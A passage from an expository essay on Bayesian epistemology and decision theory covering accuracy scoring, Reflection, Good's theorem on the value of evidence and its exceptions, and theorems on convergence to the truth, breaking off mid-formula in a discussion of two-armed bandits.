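- 0.25 if she plans to go to 1/2 on an even number and 0 on an odd one;
- 0.28 if she plans to stay at 1/6 whatever she learns.

This follows from strict propriety. The expected score of a plan is a weighted average with one term for each piece of evidence she might learn. Each term is the expected score of the credences she plans to adopt on that evidence, calculated from her present credences *given* that evidence. Strict propriety guarantees that, when expected scores are calculated from those conditional credences, the same credences have the best expected score, so planning to adopt them makes every term as good as it can be. The proof assumes that she will learn exactly one of a set of non-overlapping possibilities, that what she learns will be true, and that she can carry out her plan.

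But the gambler judges each plan's accuracy by her present credences, which make moving to 0.7 after three tails the most accurate plan. Her companion, who knew the coin was fair, calculates that the best plan is to stay at 0.5. Greaves and Wallace's theorem applies equally to both. Whether a long enough series of tosses would correct the gambler's credences is a separate question.

### Should you trust your future self?

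In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used a betting argument of the same kind to defend a further principle, *Reflection*. It requires your current credence in a claim, on the supposition that you will later have credence r in it, to be r. If you are certain that tomorrow morning you will be 80 percent confident of rain, you should be 80 percent confident now. This is sensible if you expect to be better informed by then.

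Christensen thought of a counterexample to Reflection, which *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses along with several others. A drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms, but it doesn't enable them to fly. You know that you will have taken it within the hour. Reflection requires you to be 99 percent confident *now* that you will be able to fly.

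Suppose you sensibly ignore Reflection and keep your credence at 0.01. The bookmaker buys from you, for one cent, a ticket that pays a dollar if you can fly. An hour later he sells it back to you for 99 cents. You have lost 98 cents for certain, and you could have predicted it. If you had obeyed Reflection, you would have charged him 99 cents and broken even. But you would also have spent your last sober hour believing that you could fly, with a Brier score of about 1.96, the same as the sister's on a dry day. With a credence of 0.01 you would have scored 0.0002. It would be better to leave your wallet with a friend, which prevents the loss without making your belief less accurate.

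Ordinary forgetting causes the same problem. William Talbott pointed out that a person eating spaghetti tonight may know that in a year she will have forgotten it, and will put the chance that she ate spaghetti on this date at 10 percent because she eats it one night in ten. She should not lower her confidence to 10 percent now, while she is eating it.

Christensen argued that the betting argument fails because one person's beliefs at different times need not agree, any more than two people's beliefs do. This rules out Reflection as a requirement, but it also seems to defeat the argument against the woman with the die, since the bookmaker trades with her at two different times as well.

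Briggs tries to keep one argument and drop the other by distinguishing *incoherence* from *self-doubt*, which is suspecting oneself of incoherence. To tell them apart, Briggs holds the bets fixed and asks how they would turn out if the bettor's beliefs had been different. The two weather tickets at $1.20 lose 20 cents in every possible world, whatever their owner believes there. The first bet against the drug-taker does not always lose. If the drug somehow failed to work, the bookmaker could not sell the ticket back for 99 cents, and you would keep your cent. The loss depends on a fault you expect to have later, and expecting it may be reasonable. Briggs argues that the bets against someone who fails to conditionalize belong with the weather tickets.

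On this view, Reflection is correct for people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. The rest of us should give our future opinions less weight the further we expect them to depart from that standard. Anna Mahtani objects that Briggs's test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence, and philosophers still don't agree on how to tell good betting arguments from bad ones. Similar disputes arise over bets with people who will forget having made them, as in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

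The accuracy argument doesn't support believing you can fly. Given your present credence of 0.01, you expect an inaccuracy score of about 0.02 if you keep it and about 1.94 if you move to 0.99. The argument gets this case right because it depends on how close your beliefs are to the facts, while the bookmaker's argument depends only on whether your prices today match your prices in an hour.

### What avoiding losses leaves open

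Even when these arguments succeed, they rule out very little. If your choices look as if they came from some coherent credences and utilities, you will avoid plans that are certain to turn out worse than some alternative, whether or not you hold those credences.

You can avoid sure losses without having precise credences. Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar city can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7, and she rejects a plan only if some other plan looks better on *every* credence in that range. She would then refuse to pay $1.20 for the pair of weather tickets, since refusing is 20 cents better on all of them. She could either buy a single rain ticket for 60 cents, which looks good at 0.7, or decline it, which looks good at 0.3.

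She does have to consider her bets together. If she buys the rain ticket for 60 cents at breakfast and the dry ticket for 60 cents at lunch, each purchase is permissible on its own, but together they are sure to lose her 20 cents. To avoid this, she has to compare plans for the whole day and keep to one, or at least refuse at lunch any bet that would guarantee an overall loss. She is then as safe from sure losses as somebody with a precise credence of 0.5. Many plans will still be permissible, and she can choose among them on other grounds, such as which has the least bad worst case.

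A method's good record of forecasting the weather is a reason to trust it tomorrow only if what made it work in the past will still be at work then. That is a further belief, and the record can't support it without already assuming that the past is a guide to the future. Choosing among methods of forming beliefs therefore eventually requires principles that don't come from avoiding losses, such as giving simpler hypotheses more credence or treating possibilities alike when nothing distinguishes them.

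The gambler and her companion are both immune to Dutch books, and neither has dominated credences. If the companion is right to stay at 0.5 after three tails, it is because he knows something about the coin.

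## When do accuracy and free evidence pay?

Although the gambler is immune to Dutch books, her mistake about the coin costs her money on average. The amount depends on which bets she is offered. If the prices vary in the right way, her average loss is proportional to her inaccuracy, so even a person who cares only about money has a reason to want accurate credences.

### What accuracy is worth to a bettor

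Suppose a woman has credence c in some claim E, and a machine offers her a ticket that pays a dollar if E is true. The machine picks the price at random, with every price between 0 and 1 dollar equally likely, and she buys whenever the price is below c. If E is true, she gains 1 − q on a ticket that costs q, so her average gain in dollars is

∫₀ᶜ (1 − q) dq = c − c²/2 = 1/2 − (1 − c)²/2

If E is false, she loses the price of every ticket she buys, and her average gain is

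−∫₀ᶜ q dq = −c²/2

Either way, her result is a constant minus half the squared gap between her credence and the truth value. The constant is 1/2 if E is true and 0 if E is false, whatever she believes. The Brier score counts the squared gap twice, once for E and once for its negation, so each point on her Brier score costs her 25 cents.

After three tails, the gambler has a credence of 0.7 in heads, and she makes an average of 10.5 cents per toss from this machine. Her companion, whose credence is 0.5, makes 12.5 cents. Both profit because the machine sometimes sells tickets for much less than they are worth, but the gambler also buys at prices that are too high, such as 60 cents, which lowers her average profit by 2 cents a toss. Her Brier score is worse than his by 0.08 on average, and multiplying that difference by 25 gives the 2 cents.

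The variation in prices matters. Suppose E has a 51 percent chance of being true and every ticket costs 50 cents. People with credences of 0.51 and 0.99 both buy every ticket and make a cent on each, on average. Someone with a credence of 0.49, who is nearly as accurate as the first person, never buys. With random prices, the person at 0.51 makes about 13 cents per ticket offered, and the person at 0.99 makes only about 1.5 cents, because she will pay 90 cents for a ticket worth 51.

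The statistician Mark Schervish proved a general version of this result in 1989. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains it with a decision about whether to carry an umbrella. If it rains, Alice loses 4 units of utility without an umbrella and 1 unit with one. If it stays dry, she loses 2 units if she carries it and nothing if she leaves it at home. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/5, so she should make the same choice whether her credence is 0.41 or 0.99.

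But Alice will make other decisions that depend on the rain, such as whether to cancel a picnic, and each has its own threshold. She can weight every possible threshold q by how likely she is to face it and how much would be at stake. If m(q) is that weight, the expected cost of having credence c is

- ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, from c to 1, if it rains;
- ∫ q m(q) dq, from 0 to c, if it stays dry.

Schervish proved that these costs always form a proper measure of inaccuracy, and a strictly proper one if nearly every threshold has some weight. At each threshold, Alice's own credence leads her to the act she expects to be better. Acting on a different credence would lead her to the same act or to one she expects to be worse, so she can't expect to do better that way. Conversely, apart from a few odd cases, every strictly proper measure corresponds to some set of weights.

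Equal weights give the Brier score. Weights that rise steeply towards 0 and 1 give the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the credence a person gave to the truth. Levinstein suggests that a similar score suits a homeowner thinking about fire, who should insure at a credence of 0.01 but perhaps not at 0.0001. The fit is imperfect because no ordinary decision depends on the difference between one in a million and one in ten million.

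The accuracy argument for coherence left open why inaccuracy should have a strictly proper measure. This result gives a practical reason, since someone who may face almost any bet on rain will value her credences with such a measure. But Levinstein assumes that the agent is coherent, on the grounds that she would otherwise be open to Dutch books, so the result can't replace Joyce's argument. Levinstein also assumes that the agent's acts and credences don't affect whether it rains, and that she gets no direct pleasure from her beliefs.

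The prices must not depend on her credence either. A bookmaker who knew that the gambler's credence was 0.7 could charge her 69 cents every time, and she would lose 19 cents a toss on average.

### When a true belief does harm

When one act is better if E is true and another is better if E is false, a more accurate belief about E never leads to a worse choice between them. But most decisions depend on several things at once, and a true belief about one of them can lead a person to choose the wrong act.

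The philosopher William James held that true ideas "pay", and his critics G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell replied that truths are sometimes a nuisance and falsehoods sometimes useful. In *The Truth Pays* (1980), Loewer tried to settle the matter by defining how useful a belief is for a particular decision. Its usefulness is the utility actually produced by the act that has the highest expected utility assuming the belief is true. This measure leaves out any comfort or distress that the belief causes.

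One of Loewer's examples has three acts and four equally likely states, with these utilities:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Act B | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Act C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With no further information, the agent should choose C, which has an expected utility of 3. If the actual state is 4, she gets 4. Suppose instead she first learns, correctly, that the state is either 1 or 4. Act A then has an expected utility of 4.5, so she switches to A and gets 2, which is 2 units less than she would have got without this true information.

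Learning the whole truth could not have hurt her, because she would then have chosen the best act for state 4. Before she knows anything, it is still reasonable for her to ask whether the state is 1 or 4, rather than 2 or 3. If it is 1 or 4, she will choose A and expect a utility of 4.5, and if it is 2 or 3, she will choose B and expect 3.5. Asking therefore raises her expected utility from 3 to 4, although it would lower her actual utility in state 4.

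Loewer also considers a man who wrongly believes that he has a certain disease and that a certain medicine treats it. He actually has a worse disease, which the medicine happens to cure. His false belief saves him, but it implies the true claim that the medicine treats whatever he has. Loewer proves more generally that any false belief can be replaced by a true one that is at least as useful, namely that either the original belief is true or the actual state obtains. This replacement adds the actual state to what the agent considers possible, which can change her choice only if the new act is better in that state.

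This is a weaker defense of James than it may seem. The true claim explains why the medicine works, but the man's only reason to accept that claim is his mistake about the disease. If he corrected the mistake and learned nothing else, he would stop taking the medicine.

### Why free evidence never looks like a bad deal

We usually find out whether a truth helps only after we learn it, so a more practical question is whether to look for it. If evidence is free, an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at it before she chooses, and she expects to do better if it might change her choice for the better. The Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published this central result in 1931, but philosophers usually call it *Good's theorem*, after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it again in 1967. According to Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology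 of inquiry* (2024), Ramsey also knew of it but never published it.

Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.4 that her patient is ill. Treatment has a utility of +10 if he is ill and −6 if he is healthy, and leaving him untreated has a utility of 0. If p is her credence that he is ill, the expected utility of treatment is

10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6

which is above 0 if p is greater than 0.375. At 0.4 she should treat him, and the expected utility is 0.4.

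Now suppose she can first give him a free test that is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not he is ill. Her credence that the test will be positive is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.42. If it is positive, her credence in illness rises to about 0.86, and treatment has an expected utility of about 7.71. If it is negative, her credence falls to about 0.07, and she should leave him alone. Testing first therefore has an expected utility of 0.42 × 7.71, or 3.24.

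One can prove the theorem by drawing a graph of the best expected utility available at each credence. In the doctor's case, the graph is flat at 0 up to a credence of 0.375 and then slopes upwards. In general, each act's expected utility is a straight line, and the graph follows whichever line is highest. The graph is therefore *convex*, meaning that it can bend upwards but never downwards, so a straight line joining any two points on it never passes below the graph.

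The doctor's possible later credences average out to her present one, since 0.42 × 0.86 + 0.58 × 0.07 is 0.4. The expected utility of testing is the same weighted average of the graph's heights at 0.86 and 0.07, so it is the height at 0.4 of the line joining those two points. The expected utility of deciding now is the height of the graph at 0.4, which can't be above that line. The same reasoning works for any number of acts, states and test results.

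A test that is right only 52 percent of the time would be worthless to her, because she would treat him even after a negative result, when her credence in illness would be about 0.38. But if she also had to decide whether to isolate him, and should do so only if her credence in illness was above 0.4, the test would be useful, because a negative result would take her below 0.4 and a positive one above it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows more generally that if every kind of information is at least as valuable for one decision as for another, the first decision is equivalent to the second with a further decision added. The machine with random prices is an extreme case, since it in effect adds a bet at every price, so any change in credence changes which bets are worth taking.

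In 1997 the philosopher Graham Oddie proved a version of the theorem in which accuracy replaces utility. On any strictly proper measure, an agent who conditionalizes expects free evidence to make her credences more accurate, unless she is certain that it won't change them. The 90 percent test lowers the Brier score the doctor expects for her credence about the illness from 0.48 to about 0.18, and even the test that is right 52 percent of the time lowers it very slightly.

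Which evidence is best can depend on how accuracy is measured. Levinstein imagines that Alice's team has an even chance of winning tonight. The chance is 75 percent if the player Jake is pitching and 25 percent if he is not. Alice can either find out who is pitching or try a source that has a 20 percent chance of revealing the result and will otherwise tell her nothing. Lower scores are better on both of the measures he compares. Finding out who is pitching has the better expected Brier score, 0.375 against 0.40, but the other source has the better expected logarithmic score, 0.55 against 0.56.

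In other cases, one forecast is at least as good as another for every purpose. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye compares a forecast that is right 90 percent of the time with one that is right 80 percent of the time. Someone with the better forecast could copy the results of the worse one by acting on her forecast with probability 7/8 and on its opposite otherwise, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 is 0.8. She can therefore achieve anything with the better forecast that she could achieve with the worse one.

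A source of evidence can be useful without being accurate. Levinstein imagines a man who is always certain of the wrong answer. Alice knows this about him, so she can ask his opinion, believe the opposite and be perfectly accurate.

### An expected gain

Good's theorem is about what the agent should expect, so some people will still be worse off when the agent gathers free evidence. Out of 1,000 patients like the doctor's, 400 are ill. If she treats everyone, the ill gain 4,000 units and the healthy lose 3,600, for a net gain of 400. If she tests everyone first, the net gain rises to 3,240, because 540 healthy patients are spared a useless treatment. But 40 ill patients are worse off, because they get a false negative and miss the treatment they would otherwise have had.

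These totals also assume that the doctor is right about the illness and the test, which Good's theorem does not require. Suppose the gambler can look at the last three tosses before deciding whether to buy a 60-cent ticket on heads. If she doesn't look, her credence in heads is 0.5 and she declines. If she looks and sees three tails, she buys the ticket and loses 10 cents on average. Yet she considers the look free and useful, and the theorem applies to her just as it does to the doctor.

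The theorem therefore gives people a reason to seek evidence but does not ensure that they interpret it well. More evidence also tends to be less valuable as a person's opinion settles, so she may reasonably stop looking.

### When looking changes the situation

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" if one takes it without its assumptions. There are several of these:

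- Looking costs nothing, and neither looking nor acting makes any difference to the states that matter.
- The agent is certain that she will conditionalize on what she learns.
- The things she might learn don't overlap, and she will know which of them she has learned.
- She has precise credences and maximizes expected utility, both now and after looking.

The simplest exception is evidence that isn't free. The test improves the doctor's expected result by 2.84. If she could get the same information only from a biopsy whose pain and risk amounted to a loss of 3 units for the patient, she should skip it and treat him. Her reasoning would be sound, but the situation doesn't meet the first condition.

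Information can also hurt you because of how other people react to it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits this point to the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971). Suppose a woman has a 1 percent chance of carrying a gene that will lead to $100,000 in medical bills, and an insurer will cover her for $1,000. She can take a free genetic test, but the insurer will demand to see the result. If she tests negative, she won't need the insurance, and if she tests positive, nobody will sell it to her for less than $100,000. Her average cost is $1,000 either way, but if she takes the test, she risks a loss that she could have insured against. If losing $100,000 would be more than a hundred times as bad for her as losing $1,000, she should refuse the test. The problem again comes from her situation, because the insurer sees the result. If she could take the test in secret, she should,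 and then buy the insurance only if she tested positive.

The fault is harder to identify in Newcomb's problem. An evidential decision theorist who can't see into the blue box takes only that box and expects £950,000. Suppose someone offers to show her its contents first, and the predictor foresaw whether she would look. Once she knows the contents, taking both boxes is sure to bring her £1,000 more, so she will take both whatever she sees. The predictor has probably foreseen this too and left the blue box empty. She should therefore refuse to look, and would even pay a large sum to be blindfolded. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes either way, so she has no reason to refuse to look. Critics of evidential decision theory can blame the evidential theorist's rule, while its defenders can blame a predictor who makes her choice a sign of what is in the box.

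*Learning the Value of Value Learning* also finds that people can expect large benefits from refining their view of what they value, which is different from learning about the world. This is true even in games of extreme conflict, one of the cases where the guarantee for ordinary information does not hold.

### When the agent can't use what she sees

Good's theorem assumes that the agent trusts her future self to respond correctly to the evidence. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that people often have good reason to doubt this, and that rationality can then require them to refuse free and relevant evidence. Suppose the doctor is so tired that she thinks she is as likely to read the test backwards as correctly, which makes her reading no better than a coin toss. If she acts on it, she can expect to treat half the ill patients and half the healthy ones, for an expected utility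 of 0.2. Treating without a test has an expected utility of 0.4. Given her unreliability, she should skip the test or ask a colleague to read it.

A stranger problem arises if she responds correctly to her evidence but can't tell exactly what her evidence is. Ye discusses an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of four directions, which we can number 1 to 4 around the dial. Before looking, you think all four are equally likely. Looking from where you stand rules out only the direction opposite the true one, so if the hand points to 1, you learn that it points to 4, 1 or 2.

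You can bet that the number is even or that it is odd. Either bet wins 40 cents if right and loses 60 cents if wrong. If you don't look, you decline both, because each has an expected loss of 10 cents. But if the hand points to 1 and you look, two of the three remaining possibilities are even. Your credence in "even" rises to 2/3, you bet on it, and you lose 60 cents. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, because both neighbours of the true number are even if it is odd and odd if it is even. If you look, you are certain to lose 60 cents and to become less accurate, with a Brier score of about 0.89 instead of 0.50.

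The example depends on your not knowing exactly which three directions your evidence left open. If you knew, you could work out that the hand was on the middle one. Some philosophers conclude that the example describes a real limit of human eyesight. Others doubt that evidence can ever be hidden from the person who has it, and would say that you conditionalized on the wrong thing. On either view, the problem lies in how the agent relates to her evidence, not in expected utility.

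Untidy evidence isn't always harmful. Suppose an alarm always rings if there is a fire and never otherwise, but you wouldn't notice if it stayed silent. If there is a fire, you learn that there is one. If there isn't, you learn nothing, so your evidence still leaves a fire possible. These two bodies of evidence overlap, but having the alarm can't lead you to a worse choice than having none. Pettigrew recounts how the economist John Geanakoplos (1989), and Kevin Dorst and several co-authors (2021), extended the theorem beyond tidy evidence.

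### When the decision rule is at fault

The cautious visitor who can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7 may have reason to avoid evidence even if she can identify it perfectly. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin out of her sight and offers her a 40-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. Her credence in heads is exactly 0.5, so she expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. A friend who knows both the result of the toss and tomorrow's weather offers to tell her whether it is true that either the coin landed heads and it will rain, or it landed tails and it will stay dry.

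If her friend says yes, the coin landed heads if and only if it will rain, so her credence in heads now runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If he says no, it landed heads if and only if it will stay dry, and the range is the same. Suppose she judges every bet by the worst credence in her range. At 0.3, the ticket has an expected loss of 10 cents, so she declines it. She knows in advance that she will decline the ticket whatever her friend says, so she would pay up to 10 cents not to hear him.

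Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that Good's theorem can fail for imprecise credences. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not hold under plausible existing rules for choosing with such credences. Yet anyone with a single credence from the visitor's range, whether 0.3, 0.7 or something between, would be happy to listen to the friend. The harm arises because the visitor applies her rule for combining the credences again after she hears the answer. If she could decide beforehand to buy the ticket whatever the answer, and keep to that decision, listening would do her no harm.

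Risk aversion has a similar effect. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule for people who want to give extra weight to bad outcomes. They start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each successive improvement, which they may multiply by something smaller than the probability p of getting at least that much, such as p². In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) apply this rule to the 100-ticket draw that leads many people to violate the sure-thing principle, but with smaller prizes. The first option now pays $1,000, and the second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest.

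If each dollar is worth the same to her, a person who uses p² values the first option at $1,000 and the second at

0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = $990.10

so she prefers the first. But if she learns that her ticket is one of 1 to 11, the second option is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, and she will switch to it. If her ticket is one of the others, both options pay the same. To look before choosing is therefore equivalent to taking the second option, and she would pay nearly $10 not to look. The economist Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that any rule that violates the sure-thing principle leads to cases of this kind, if people choose afresh after they learn something.

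Ye responds by restricting the principle to *resolute* agents, who are certain to follow whichever available plan looked best before they got the evidence. The person with the tickets would then decide to take the $1,000 whatever she learned, so looking would be harmless. But if she learns that her ticket is one of 1 to 11, she has to take an option she now thinks is worse, only because she had planned to. Many decision theorists think a rational person wouldn't do this, and if they are right, the rule itself is at fault.

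In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argued that the risk of misleading evidence can make it unwise to look for more before acting. She hoped to confine this problem to action, and distinguished it from the question of whether a person who simply wants to know the truth ought to look. Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that the two questions are more closely connected. They hold that one should judge evidence-gathering by its likely effect on accuracy. For example, it would be responsible to refuse a quick test that would destroy the only sample and so prevent a better test later. If a person may be cautious about risks to her money, she may presumably be cautious about risks to her accuracy too, and evidence nearly always carries some risk of making her less accurate. They show that if Buchak's rule is rational, then avoiding free evidence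 can be commendable even for someone who cares only about the truth.

They leave open whether to accept this or to reject the rule. Ye argues that gathering evidence is good for a resolute person's accuracy as well as for her choices. But it is easier to see how she could stick to a ticket than how she could stick to a credence she has seen evidence against.

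## Do rational agents learn the truth in the long run?

Suppose the gambler keeps playing and conditionalizes on every toss. Her credence of 0.7 in heads after three tails might come from a credence of 0.8 that the coin is "switchy", so that heads follows three tails 75 percent of the time, and a credence of 0.2 that it is fair (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7). The coin is in fact fair, so heads will follow three tails about half the time. After 20 such cases, ten of them heads, her credence in the switchy hypothesis has dropped to 0.18 and her credence in heads to about 0.55. After 100 cases, 50 of them heads, her credence in heads is within a millionth of 0.5.

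She corrected her mistake simply by watching the coin. Several theorems extend this result far beyond coins, but their conditions matter a great deal.

### Three theorems about learning

*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), by the philosopher Simon Huttegger, describes an agent who observes an endless series of coin tosses and conditionalizes on each one. She is certain in advance that her credence in any claim about the whole series, such as that half the tosses land heads in the long run, will approach 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The mathematician Paul Lévy proved this basic result in 1937, and Joseph Doob later proved a more general theorem that implies it.

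The proof starts from a fact also used in Good's theorem, that an agent's possible later credences average out to her present one. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the claim is true, and its price always equals her credence. A trader buys a ticket whenever the price falls to 40 cents or less and sells it when the price reaches 60 cents or more. He makes at least 20 cents on each sale and can lose at most 40 cents, on a last ticket that he never sells. She considers every trade fair, so she expects him to make zero profit on average, and she must therefore expect no more than two sales on average. The same argument works for any other pair of prices. She is therefore certain that her credence won't swing back and forth forever. It settles on the truth because the tosses together determine whether the claim is true.

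The theorem requires her credences to be *countably additive*, which means that the addition rule for incompatible claims also holds for infinite lists of them. It also requires evidence that can settle the question. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, imagines an agent who wants to know whether a coin favours heads or tails by two to one, and also whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Tossing the coin for ever would answer only the first question.

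Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a similar result for sentences in a formal language that contains arithmetic and terms for what the agent observes. She can choose what to test next based on what she already knows. If the possible observations would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds, she is again certain that her credence in each sentence will approach its truth value. They also showed that, under similar conditions, two agents who give credence 0 to roughly the same sentences are both certain that their credences will converge as they share more evidence.

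The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about agreement in their 1962 paper *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*. Suppose two people see the same observations, and whenever the second gives an event credence 0, so does the first. Then the first is certain that their forecasts of the entire future will become arbitrarily close as observations accumulate.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, simulates a sceptic who starts out expecting heads 11 percent of the time and an optimist who expects it 89 percent of the time. Both watch a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but the probabilities they give to some claims about the endless run of future tosses still differ by 23 points.

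Two people can agree on something false, but we can replace the first person's credences with the actual chances. If everything you give credence 0 also has chance 0, then with chance 1 your forecasts will come to match the chances. The gambler meets this condition because she gave the fair-coin hypothesis a credence of 0.2, so her success didn't depend only on her own opinion of her prospects.

### Certain by whose lights?

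Now suppose the gambler is certain from the start that heads follows three tails 70 percent of the time. Conditionalization only rescales her earlier credences, so her credence of 0 in the fair-coin hypothesis stays at 0, even after a million tosses. Gaifman and Snir describe a credence of 0 in a consistent sentence as a kind of dogmatism, because no evidence can change it.

Even a tiny credence in the fair hypothesis would have made a large difference. If she had considered the switchy hypothesis a billion times as likely as the fair one, about 144 cases of three tails in a row would have made them equally likely in her view, and those take some 1,150 tosses to collect. But the theorems put no limit on how long convergence can take, and a person with stronger opinions or fewer observations could remain wrong for the rest of her life.

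If she excludes the truth but considers several false hypotheses, she can still learn something. In simple cases, she becomes nearly certain of the hypothesis closest to the truth, though she may not realize that they are all false. For example, if she thinks that heads follows three tails either 60 or 90 percent of the time, enough flips of a fair coin will make her nearly certain that the figure is 60 percent. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) studies this kind of case for much more complicated data.

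Doob's theorem applies to the dogmatic gambler too. She gives credence 1 to her credences converging to the truth, because she also gives credence 1 to heads following three tails 70 percent of the time. According to *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity*, the philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman complained that the theorems describe what agents believe about their future opinions, not what those opinions will be.

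Nobody can give every possibility some credence, though it would help her if she could. At most ten infinite sequences can each have a credence of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on. The sequences that get any credence therefore fit on a single numbered list, but there are too many infinite sequences to fit on one. Gaifman and Snir showed that one can always make a definable set of credences less dogmatic, but only by making it more complex.

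A person can learn the bias of a coin without giving any particular bias a positive credence. Belot explains a theorem of the statistician David Freedman about repeated, independent trials with finitely many possible outcomes. According to the theorem, if a person gives some credence to every range of chances around the true ones, however narrow, then with probability 1 her credence will concentrate on the true chances.

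Freedman also found that this fails when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For any two hypotheses about the chances, an agent can start with credences that leave room for the first in this way, update correctly, and still become ever more confident of the second when the first is true.

An agent who is certain of success gives credence 0 to the cases where she would fail. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) shows that, for standard classes of claims, these cases are not arbitrary if a computer could calculate her credences. She succeeds on exactly the sequences that are random by her own credences, meaning roughly that they pass every computable test for being a typical outcome. But this doesn't help the dogmatic gambler, because her credences imply that heads follows three tails 70 percent of the time in a typical sequence,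 and a fair coin won't produce such a sequence.

### Must a rational agent be sure of success?

Belot thinks that the theorems are an embarrassment for the view that rational people have coherent credences and conditionalize. Suppose someone watches coin tosses and wonders whether, from some point on, they will all land heads or all land tails. No finite number of tosses can settle this. Belot calls her *open-minded* if, whatever she has seen so far, one sequence of further tosses would leave her credence that this will happen at 1/2 or higher, and another would leave it below 1/2.

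An adversary who chose the results could keep such a person wavering forever. He would show her enough heads in a row to raise her credence above 1/2, then mix in tails until it fell below 1/2, and repeat. A great many sequences would have this effect. Suppose two players take turns adding a block of results of any length. The first wants her to settle on the truth, and the second wants her to waver forever. The second can always win, because on each turn he can add a block that takes her credence above 1/2 and then below it. In topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and limits, a set of sequences counts as large, and its members as typical, if the second player can always make the sequence fall in that set.

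Doob's theorem, however, implies that she must give credence 0 to the set of all these sequences. Belot grants that any open-minded method would fail on them, whether or not it used credences. But he objects that the Bayesian norms require her to be certain that she won't fail, even though she can see how hard the problem is.

The philosopher Adam Elga replied in 2016 that a rational agent can be humbler if she gives up countable additivity. Suppose she is watching a lamp. She has credence 1/2 that it will stay on forever and 1/2 that it will go out one day, but credence 0 that it will go out on any particular day. On either hypothesis, she gives credence 0 to its going out by any given day, so her credences stay at 1/2 for as long as the lamp stays on. If it never goes out, she will never get closer to the truth, and she starts out with credence 1/2 that this will happen. Elga's own result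 is stronger, since it shows that such an agent can be *certain* that she won't converge to the truth.

This humility exposes her to a sure loss. She considers a ticket that pays a dollar if the lamp goes out on a particular day worthless, so she will give a bookmaker one for each day for free. He then sells her a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the lamp ever goes out. If it does, they owe each other a dollar, and if it doesn't, neither owes anything. She loses 50 cents either way. The converse of the Dutch book theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only finite sets of bets. Some philosophers think that nobody needs to worry about a sure loss that requires infinitely many bets.

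Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, keeps countable additivity but questions whether infinite sequences should matter so much. If an agent gives some credence to every finite series of tosses, then each sequence on which she would fail to learn the truth can be matched, for any finite number of tosses, by a sequence on which she would succeed. No observer could ever tell the two kinds of sequence apart. Huttegger therefore treats two claims as the same if the agent gives credence 0 to the cases in which they differ, which removes the failures from the theory.

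This makes sense for people who will only see finitely many tosses. But it uses the agent's own credences to decide which differences to ignore, so it can't reassure anyone who doubts those credences. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger gives a different reply, using a mathematical theory with infinitely large numbers. Suppose the coin will be tossed an infinitely large number of times and an agent wonders about the last toss. After seeing any finite number of tosses, she can keep her credence in heads at 1/2 and expect never to learn the answer. But she can still expect to learn the long-run frequency of heads.

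Others object to Belot's way of measuring how common failure is. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022), by Jessi Cisewski and colleagues, points out that using topological size as a guide to credence leads to extreme opinions. In a topologically typical series of coin tosses, the proportion of heads never settles down, and hardly anyone expects that of a coin. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that this objection attacks conditions Belot never endorsed. A person can reject topology as a guide to her credences and still think it odd that rationality should forbid her to allow for failure.

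### When choosing well stops the learning

In all these theorems, the agent keeps receiving evidence whatever it does, but in ordinary life the evidence people get often depends on what they choose. A shopkeeper who charges £5 for a lamp finds out how many customers will pay £5, but not how many would pay £8. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) compared this seller to a person choosing between two slot machines, and found that a seller who follows the best possible pricing strategy may never learn which price is best.

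Suppose each pull of a machine either pays a dollar or nothing. An agent knows that machine A pays half the time. Machine B pays either 70 percent or 30 percent of the time, and she has a credence of 0.6 that it is 70. Each success on B multiplies the odds that it is the good kind by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. After s successes and f failures the odds are

1.5 × (7/3)^(s − f)

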